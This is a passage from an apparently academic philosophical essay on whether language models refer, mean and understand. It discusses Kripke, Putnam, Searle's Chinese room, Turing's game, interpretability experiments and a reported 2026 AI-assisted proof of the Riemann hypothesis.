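Mandelkern and Linzen dispute the first premise, at least if it requires substantial intentions. In their example, Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so the only thing of substance that Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else. Yet his text seems to say something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel, so Luke's beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano. According to externalism, a philosophical tradition that goes back to Kripke and Putnam, the connection is historical. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

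The text that models learn from has the same kind of history. Bender and Koller's model receives only form, but people have used those forms to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for reference whether or not the model has any access to it. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a text screen. If he learned to write about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano. The example works well against the idea that reference requires seeing and touching things. It is less helpful about intentions, because Izzy presumably has them when he writes "Get me out of here!"

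Kripke thought that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and so is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require a very light intention of this sort, one that a small child could have, and they leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this intention would not be enough even if models had it, because choosing between the two meanings of "bat" takes a specific intention, not just a general one to go along with the community.

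In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2025 that the history of a word cannot produce reference by itself. On Kripke's picture, an intention at each link in the chain of speakers carries the reference along. Ostertag starts from Putnam's imagined planet, where the stuff in the rivers looks like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. History explains why our word "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since nobody here has ever come across XYZ. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every time people have pointed at water, they have also pointed at oxygen. Ostertag tries adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment, and something has to determine which of their uses everyone else is deferring to.

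Ostertag's question shows that people's minds must play some part in how a word first gets its reference. Those who first used the word "water" were presumably interested in the stuff they drank and not in one of its ingredients. But it doesn't follow that everything that later reproduces the word must add an intention of its own. A photocopy of a chemistry textbook refers to water, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept, even though a photocopier has no intentions.

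In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch develops this possibility. He grants the second premise by assuming that models have no mental states, but rejects the first. He distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. Later uses are mostly automatic, so he thinks it is enough that speakers don't intend to depart from the earlier use. Picking up a name takes more, because something has to ensure that the newcomer will go on using it as others did. People usually ensure this by intending to use the name that way, while a model's design ensures it because training makes the model use words as the texts use them. Koch argues that Kripke required an intention only to secure this continuity and to rule out cases like the aardvark.

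He limits the claim to names and some general terms, and to what the words refer to rather than what the model refers to. The claim about design also seems a little too strong. Training ensures that a model puts "Peano" in the sort of places where people put it, but that doesn't quite ensure that the name refers to the same man. The reference could differ if, for example, the training texts mixed up two people called Peano so thoroughly that the model merged them. But people merge namesakes too, and nobody concludes that all the names they use are meaningless.

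A theory of names does not explain how a whole sentence gets its meaning, especially a new one. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest an answer using a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Each word inherits its meaning from earlier uses, and the program preserves the sentence's grammar. If a program that picked words at random happened to produce the same sentence, Lederman and Mahowald would call that sentence meaningless. They think language models resemble the first program, because their output depends on whether the text they learn from is intelligible, so a model that learned from gibberish would write gibberish.

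Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model responds only to statistics. If a community wrote exactly the same texts as English speakers but meant very different things by them, a model trained on that community's texts would learn the same weights as one trained on English. That is true, but an externalist would expect it. People on Putnam's Twin Earth could have the same thoughts as people here, and their word "water" would still refer to XYZ rather than H2O. Similarly, the sentences of a model trained on the imagined community's texts could mean what that community's sentences mean.

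### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), start from a different theory of meaning. They hold that a word's meaning comes from the role of the associated concept, that is, how that concept relates to others. This also challenges the first premise, because a concept could have such a role in a system without communicative intentions.

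The theory works best for logical words. Roughly, someone means "and" by a word if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". On this theory, a model that reliably does this would mean "and" too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that these rules describe only a pattern. An electrical circuit whose lamp lights when two switches are both on has the same pattern, and it doesn't mean anything. They argue that the rules define "and" only if A and B already stand for propositions, and they think a model's outputs never do.

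Piantadosi and Hill's theory is about how words relate to a great many others, so the circuit is a fair objection only to a theory that looks at one word by itself. A model that writes "Peano taught in Bologna" will also answer yes when asked whether Peano taught in Italy, had a job, and was alive at the time. Only a very unusual electrical circuit would match all of these relations. Names are a harder problem for the theory. Luke's "Peano" has the role of a name for whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which would make it refer to Gödel. Conceptual role seems to explain "and" and "taught" better than it explains "Peano", while history explains "Peano" better than it explains "and", so someone who thinks the whole sentence has meaning may need both theories.

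### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald also argue against the second premise. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training data.

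They look for a person whose intentions could have given the text its meaning. The people who rated answers during training are one possibility, but models without that stage can probably do the task as well. Another is the user who wrote the prompt, but a program could have produced the same prompt by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer. The reader's interpretation is the most promising candidate, but then it is hard to explain why letters formed in the sand by wind don't refer when somebody reads them.

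If the model intended to use the name for Robespierre, there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions, covers many situations and is easy to use. Supposing that an apple has desires doesn't help us predict when it will fall. But if we suppose that a language model believes Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict quite well what it will write about Lu, and far more easily than from its billions of weights. On this view, models have intentions of a sort, and they don't have to be conscious to have them. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence for this, and they have some sympathy with the alternative view that the new name refers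 to nobody.

The description of Marion Starlight also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just fairly well, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something must have selected him. The model might have already chosen him when it started writing, which would be rather like an intention. But it might also have produced one plausible detail after another without settling on anyone. To test this, one could stop the model after the first sentence, ask it many times who the person is, and see whether it always gives the same name. Scattered answers would count against an intention, though consistent ones would not prove that it had one.

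### Speech without respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, draws on moral philosophy to argue that chatbots do not assert anything. He uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word as part of a joint inquiry. This requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the other person's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly. In a joint activity, people who receive this respect owe it in return, since otherwise they would be taking advantage of the other person. But a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes the chatbot nothing, whereas she would owe a friend an apology for walking away while the friend was in the middle of a sentence. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot cannot have had discursive respect for the user, and so cannot have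 asserted anything.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe a model to what the model can do. Almotahari suggests that we may owe models nothing because nobody can make them feel small. A system that can't feel small might still reliably find out what people want to know and tell them the truth about it. He would answer that this is not respect, because respect places others under an obligation. But then the claim that models can't assert depends on their moral status, and it gives no reason to trust what they write less.

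Almotahari also uses the conclusion against Mandelkern and Linzen. He treats it as a platitude that belonging to a linguistic community enables someone to speak cooperatively with its other members. He argues that models can't do this, so they don't belong to such a community and can't inherit reference from it. This argument seems to exclude too much. He accepts that very young children don't make assertions in his sense either, yet a toddler who says "Grandma" is surely referring to her grandmother.

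### The sentence about Peano

Suppose a user asks a language model about the mathematician Peano, and it writes "Peano taught in Bologna". The theorists state some of the verdicts below themselves, and the others follow from what they say.

| Theory | Does "Peano" refer to Peano? | Is the sentence false? | Who means it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grice | The conventions of English decide | Yes, as an English sentence | Nobody, unless the model has a communicative intention |
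| Bender and Koller | Probably only as readers take it | Probably only as readers take it | Nobody |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | Only on its ersatz meaning | Nobody, though readers pretend that someone does |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the speech community | Yes, on the same condition | Left open |
| Ostertag | Only if the model can intend to follow earlier use, or if reference doesn't require this | Yes, on the same condition | He doubts that the model does |
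| Koch | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes, if the name's role picks him out | Yes, on the same condition | Nobody has to |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, by inheritance | Yes | The model, if interpretationism is true |
| Almotahari | Not through membership of a community | Left open | Nobody asserts it |
| Baggio and Murphy | No, because only people refer, but the sentence is about him | Yes, judged as if a person had produced it | Nobody |

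A fact-checker could work with almost any row of this table, since even Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow her to read the sentence as English and mark it wrong. The theories differ more when several people share a name. Suppose the user asked about her neighbour, also called Peano, who did teach in Bologna. Most people would call the model's answer true. But it would be a false statement about the mathematician under a theory that traced every "Peano" in the output to the most common source in the training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem with the name "Muhammad", which such a theory might take to refer to a famous boxer whenever a chatbot used it. Koch can avoid the problem because he allows a model to pick up a name from the user's message.

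### Reflexivity without a speaker

Suppose Koch is right that the model's words refer even though it intends nothing. After coding the parenting interviews, the model writes, "I assumed that the speaker was reviewing their own choices." Most of these words could get their meaning from a history of earlier uses, as "Peano" does, but no such history can determine what "I" refers to, because that depends on who is using it. Baggio and Murphy raise this problem for "I" and "here" in a model's output. "I" might refer to the network, which is handling thousands of other conversations at the same time, to the one run of it that produced these codes, or to the character that the text presents. A statement may be true of one of these and false of another.

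The model can avoid the problem by leaving out the pronoun. It might write, "The label on passage 12 presupposes that the speaker was reviewing their own choices." A researcher can check this by reading the passage and the label. Reflexivity in the functional sense requires sentences that are about the codes and can be wrong about them, but nobody has to mean those sentences in Grice's way. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a label that means nothing until somebody reads it can still help a researcher notice something she had missed in the interview.

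The absence of a speaker does matter in another way. When a researcher writes that her childhood led her to misread an interview, her readers believe it partly because they recognise that she is telling them so, as Grice's third condition requires. They can also hold her responsible for the claim. Readers of a model's list can't rely on a speaker in this way. They can check what a label presupposes, but if the model writes that it chose the label because the interviewer's question suggested it, rereading the transcript won't show whether that was the cause.

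## Whether a language model understands what it processes

A medical textbook contains meaningful sentences without understanding them, so a language model could also produce meaningful text without understanding it. This matters to the argument from meaning because an analyst who did not understand a remark could hardly interpret what it meant to the person who made it. The signatories of the open letter think that generative AI understands neither the world nor language. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the question as an open debate and separates evidence about a model's behavior from evidence about its internal representations and mechanisms. The best-known philosophical arguments are older than language models, and some of their defenders think that neither kind of evidence could change the answer.

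### Turing's game

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

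Turing's prediction that machines would pass for human in short conversations came true somewhat late. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so some of them were easy to fool.

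Passing the Turing test does not prove that a machine thinks. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Turing never made passing it a logically sufficient condition for thought. He did not make it a necessary condition either, since he allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He also expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That prediction is about how people use the word "thinking", and it could come true without anyone learning anything about machines.

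Two of the objections Turing answered come up again in the debate about reflexivity. One came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure something thinks is to be that thing, we can't be sure that other people think either. He suggested an oral examination instead. In his example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

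Current models easily give answers like these. But Turing's reply works only against someone who thinks that the only way to know whether something thinks is to be that thing. Jefferson could have said that other people have brains like his and a computer does not, which is a reason to treat people and computers differently. The oral examination is a better test of whether the poet understands what the words do in the poem than of whether the poet feels anything.

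The other objection is that a machine will never do certain things, such as enjoy strawberries and cream, do something really new, or be the subject of its own thought. Turing thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could do only one job. He replied that a machine can be its own subject matter, at least in the sense that an equation is its subject matter while it is solving it. It could help to write its own programs, or predict the effects of changes to its own structure. He noticed that describing how a machine might do one of these things rarely impressed the critics, because they thought any mechanical method "rather base".

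### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers claimed that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such stories. Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it in *Minds, brains, and programs*.

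John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. The slips contain questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that he is being asked questions or giving answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the argument roughly as follows.

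1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the baskets and his notes, and the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

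Searle's answer assumes that whatever happens inside a person's head belongs to that person's understanding, which several philosophers have denied. David Cole points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply does not give Searle's height or breakfast. Searle's beliefs and memories do not influence the answers. If running the program creates any understanding, Cole argues, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it. This shows that the second premise does not by itself establish the conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to think that anyone in the room understands Chinese. Searle thought it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand the language.

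It is hard to know how far to trust the intuition that nothing in the room understands, because it may come from wrongly picturing a man leafing through a rule book. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At one operation per second, a person would need more than six thousand years to do them.

According to the robot reply, if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to things such as hamburgers. Searle first noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only follows rules. The reply matters more today because many language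 models process images and sound. Searle's answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because he again judges what the whole robot understands by what the man inside understands.

According to the other minds reply, which repeats Turing's remark about other people, we credit people with understanding because of how they behave, so to be consistent we must do the same for computers. Searle dismissed this in a few lines, saying that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That is fair, but it means his argument offers no test, because if a room behaves exactly like a Chinese speaker, nobody outside can tell from its behaviour whether Searle is right.

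Searle's claim in the Chinese Room argument was only that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether Martians with a different chemistry could understand things and whether people might one day build something that understands. People often take the argument to prove more than this. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), for example, describes language models as "modern artifacts in the Chinese Room" that answer without genuine understanding. This needs the further premise that nothing about a model except its program is relevant to whether it understands. Searle believed that of ordinary computers, but his thought experiment doesn't establish it.

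### Whether syntax could be enough

A decade later, Searle (1990) restated his case in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, using "syntax" for formal shapes and rules and "semantics" for meaning. He argued that programs are purely syntactic, that minds have semantics, and that syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it. He concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

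Searle called this claim true by definition "at one level", and said he had not spent much time arguing for it because he took it to be a logical truth. He goes further in an extract from his book *Minds, Brains and Science*, reproduced in Lee's *Searle* (2002), where he writes that a computer is "by definition" unable to duplicate thoughts and feelings, however well it simulates them.

A programmer defines a program's operations without mentioning meaning, but this does not show that the operations are insufficient for meaning. A description can settle something it doesn't mention. For example, a list of which dots on a page are black doesn't mention symmetry, yet it settles whether the pattern is symmetrical. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether syntax could settle meaning in a similar way.

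Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, accused Searle of begging the question and offered a parallel argument. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have replied that forces by themselves are not sufficient for light, and tried to prove it by waving a magnet in a dark room and showing that the room stays dark. Waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for anyone to see by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the demonstration would not have refuted Maxwell.

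Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have causal powers, whereas 0s and 1s have none except to bring about the next step of the program. He added that if his critics appeal to the physics of the computer, they have given up strong AI, which holds that the material is irrelevant. But strong AI requires only that many materials would work, just as a wheel can be made of wood or steel. The program still has to run on something physical, and nobody in the debate thinks that a printout of it understands Chinese.

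Searle also gave an argument that does not depend on definitions. In the room, he could decide to interpret the symbols as chess moves, and someone looking in could take them for predictions about the stock market. He concluded that the symbols have no meaning of their own, since nothing in their shapes favours one interpretation. But an interpretation has to fit every symbol and every rule. A few slips of paper could stand for chess moves, but it is hard to see how months of conversation about breakfast, politics and the weather could also be a series of legal games, except under a code contrived for the purpose. Searle's argument for his principle is therefore much less secure than a logical truth would be.

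Searle was more convincing when he insisted that his Chinese room argument also applies to neural networks. Churchland and Churchland thought that brain-like networks escape it because they don't work by applying rules to symbols. Searle imagined a gymnasium full of people doing the work of the individual neurons, and pointed out that one person could carry out the same computation step by step. One person could also do this for a language model, since it runs on ordinary digital hardware. If Searle's argument works against Schank's programs, it works against language models too.

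### Predicting the next word

The most common objection now is that a language model only predicts the next word. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which defends the view that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and understanding, Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that either is just that. Cappelen and Dever also consider a sceptic who says that next-word prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has accepted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

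Cappelen and Dever overlook another option. A sceptic could describe the outputs in terms that everyone accepts, such as "it answered 95 of 100 questions correctly", and argue that memorised patterns explain them better than understanding does. This argument avoids begging the question but requires evidence about the particular model. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise hold that the claim that language models just predict the next word needs further justification.

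Millière and Buckner (2024) define the mistake more exactly in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Someone commits the "Redescription Fallacy" by arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. The argument would be valid only with evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the capacity. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) applies similar reasoning to critics who say that a model only predicts the next token. These critics rightly find it too low-level to say that a model only multiplies numbers, because that leaves out what the numbers are for. But their own description may also leave something out, so they need a reason for stopping there.

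Training scores only a network's outputs, so any internal process that produces the same outputs gets the same score. The training goal therefore does not determine what the network computes. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on nearly all the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right as well. The researchers examined its weights and found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by combining rotations. The goal was the same throughout, so a person who knew only the goal could not have said whether the network contained a list of answers or a method for working them out.

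Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also think that misconceptions about optimisation underlie the argument that language models can't understand because their training goal is simple. That argument leaves out the later stages of training, which reward more than prediction.

Still, the claim about next words is partly right, because training on next tokens affects what a model learns and can lead it to learn the wrong thing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a task where this happens. The network is given a map on which several paths lead out from a centre, and it has to write down the path to a given goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead to the goal. But during training the network is given the correct answer up to the step it has to predict, so it can get every step after the first by continuing along the same path.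 It learns to do that and never learns to look ahead. On new maps it picks the first step more or less at random, so with five paths it succeeds about a fifth of the time.

A model can also produce probable text when the right answer is improbable. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51 per cent of them when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is identical. The group later found a similar but weaker effect in o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason. These results somewhat support the prediction that models will turn an interviewee's odd remark into a more normal one. They suggest a tendency that developers can reduce, but they do not support the claim that a system with this training goal cannot understand anything.

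### What researchers have found inside

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model works out its replies or looks them up in a list. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation and looks up the next one. It would pass Turing's test without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence about how trained models process information, as well as what they output.

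Kenneth Li and colleagues provided an influential example in 2022, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and turning over the opponent's discs that they enclose. The researchers trained a small network to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. They did not give it the board or the rules, but only about one in ten thousand of its moves was illegal. They also trained simpler programs, called probes, to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent when they used an untrained network.

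A probe might find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the network's internal numbers to represent a board with one disc's colour flipped. The network's list of legal moves then matched the altered board, with about 0.1 mistakes per position instead of 2.7. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have been relying on remembered games. It had something like a model of the board and used it to choose moves.

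Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic intervened in a similar way on a full-sized language model in 2025. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity corresponding to Texas before it wrote "Austin". When they replaced that activity with activity for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". It had apparently worked out the state and then the capital, as a person might, and had not merely learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" go together. But they said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

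Other work from 2025 suggests that a network can predict accurately with a poor model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but its predictions fitted a nonsensical law that was different for each group of solar systems. They also tested whether Othello networks could reconstruct the board, and the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one.

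These results conflict less than they seem to. A network learns about the world behind the text to the extent that this helps it predict, and sometimes it can predict well without learning the rest. Predicting the next move in Othello requires information about most of the board, whereas a planet's next position can be predicted mainly from its recent positions. The results therefore don't show whether models understand in general, and researchers have to find out, one subject at a time, which parts of the world a model has represented.

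### Explaining something and using it

Interviewers and analysts need to keep track of what other people believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In a common test, a child hears about a woman who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has not looked inside. A child who says the woman believes the bag contains chocolate has separated her belief from the facts. Keller and Eisenmann review attempts to give such tests to models. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman found that when he made the bag transparent, an older model, GPT-3.5, often answered that the woman believed the label, although she could see the popcorn.

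These errors suggest that the model had learned the usual story and had no idea of belief. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors disappeared when they stated that the character can see what is in a transparent bag. Perhaps the model could represent beliefs but often missed facts about seeing that people don't bother to write down. Either would be a failure of understanding, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about interviews. A model that has no idea of belief will misread participants constantly, while one that misses unstated physical facts will mostly go wrong where a story depends on what someone could see or touch.

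Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from bad performance that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they lack thoughts. This is right about minds in general, but it helps less in deciding whether a system understands a particular concept. A child who calls every animal a dog has not understood "dog", however rich her mental life is.

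In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. The researchers then asked the models to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. When the models had to tell examples from non-examples, their average error score was 0.55, where 0 means no errors and 1 is no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme. Teachers ask for definitions because a student who can state one can usually also use it. This was less reliably true of the models, so a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student. These were models of early 2025, and later ones may do better.

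Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that success and correct explanation can each occur without the other. In one experiment, models chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for a processor. Their choices often made programs better for reasons other than the ones they gave, and success was 31 percentage points more common than correct explanation. In the other, models adjusted the settings that control how a neural network trains. They often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and correct explanation was 30 points more common than success. The explanations were equally coherent in both experiments, so a reader could not have told from the text which kind of failure had occurred.

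Chacón Sartori connects the difference to how much a model can observe. If *C* stands for the true causes and *O* for what the model can observe, the gap between them is

Gap(*C*, *O*) = 1 − *I*(*O*; *C*) / *H*(*C*),

where *H*(*C*) measures how uncertain the causes are to begin with, and *I*(*O*; *C*) measures how much of that uncertainty the observations remove. Imagine a fault that has two equally likely causes and a gauge that points to the right one. The gap is 0 if the gauge is always right, about 0.47 if it is right nine times in ten, and 1 if it is right half the time. The compiler task has a large gap, because much of what happens inside a processor is hidden. With only two tasks, though, many other differences between them could explain the result, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total swing of 61 points runs from 33 to 91.

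In people, too, the ability to explain something and the ability to do it can be separate. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and a doctor may diagnose a disease that she can't cure. Chacón Sartori therefore holds that a model understands why something works only if its explanation is coherent and matches the facts, and its action is based on that explanation. A model that recodes seven passages and gives a good reason for doing so meets the last condition only if that reason led it to recode them.

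This is a functional account of understanding, and it allows for degrees. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar approach, crediting current models with "functional understanding in bounded domains" because they can apply what they have learned to new cases and reason in several steps. It also says that they lack a body, do not learn continuously, and have no stable internal state that would support understanding as people experience it. Searle's later writings tie understanding closely to consciousness, and on that account the experiments on Othello and rhyme would be weak evidence for or against understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects this tie could hold that a program understands without being conscious. The functional account is more useful for interview analysis because it concerns what an analyst will get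 right or wrong.

### The ambiguity argument

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) offers what he calls a semi-formal proof that language models cannot understand anything they write.

1. A language pairs each word with exactly one concept.
2. Two communities in very different worlds could have no concepts in common and still have the same number of concepts, the same words, and the same probability of each word in each context.
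3. A language model learns only the words and the probabilities.
4. So nothing that the model has learned determines which community's concepts its words express.
5. So the model does not understand its words.

The one-to-one pairing is false, as "bat" shows, but Nissani introduces it as a simplification and it probably does little harm.

Nissani supports the second premise by arguing that whatever exists is possible. One community has a language with certain probabilities, so another could have a language with the same ones. This is plausible for a very small language. If all we had were texts in which "ip" and "op" alternate, the words could mean day and night, or high tide and low tide. But he also holds that the probabilities result from the meanings of the words and the relations among concepts. English texts include arithmetic, recipes, contracts and arguments about what follows from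 what. For another community's texts to match all of them, its language would need words that behave exactly like "not", "seven", "because" and "before". It is then hard to maintain that the two communities share no concepts. The existence of one such language is no evidence that a second could exist with entirely different concepts.

A weaker version of the premise may still be true. As in Putnam's Twin Earth, two worlds could produce matching texts in which a few words refer to different things, and nobody who learned only from the texts could tell which world they came from. But people understood "water" for thousands of years before anyone could have distinguished H₂O from a lookalike, so understanding a word does not seem to require the ability to make such distinctions.

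The third premise is the least secure, because Nissani infers what a model learns from what its training rewards. The Othello network's training rewarded only legal continuations, but the network also learned to represent the board. Nissani's evidence that people have concepts includes cells that neurologists have found in the human brain, which respond to one person or thing, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, in whatever form it appears. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have found similar responses in artificial networks. In 2024, for example, Anthropic described a pattern of activity in one of its models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. If the brain cells are evidence that people have concepts, such patterns are at least some evidence that models do too.

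### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a simple estimate. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it. Alpöge guided the approach, but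 he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A follower of Searle can say that Claude did not understand any of the proof it wrote. On Searle's view, a man in a room with a long enough rule book and no knowledge of mathematics could have written the same proof. The software that checked the proof also applies rules to symbols, and few people think that it understands number theory. But the proof is valid whether or not Claude understood it, so the hypothesis is true and mathematicians can rely on it.

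The proof does not refute Searle either. If understanding requires consciousness or the causal powers of a brain, a correct proof is not evidence that its author has either. Someone who says Claude must have understood because it succeeded is using "understood" in a functional sense, which is not the sense Searle meant.

The proof does refute some predictions that people have based on the denial that language models understand. Turing's list of supposed machine disabilities included being unable to do "something really new", and many critics of language models have thought that a system trained on existing text could only rearrange it. A critic who expected a lack of understanding to keep machines from proving famous conjectures now has to give up either that expectation or the claim that Claude lacks understanding. If the critic keeps the claim, it becomes less useful for predicting what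 a system will fail to do.

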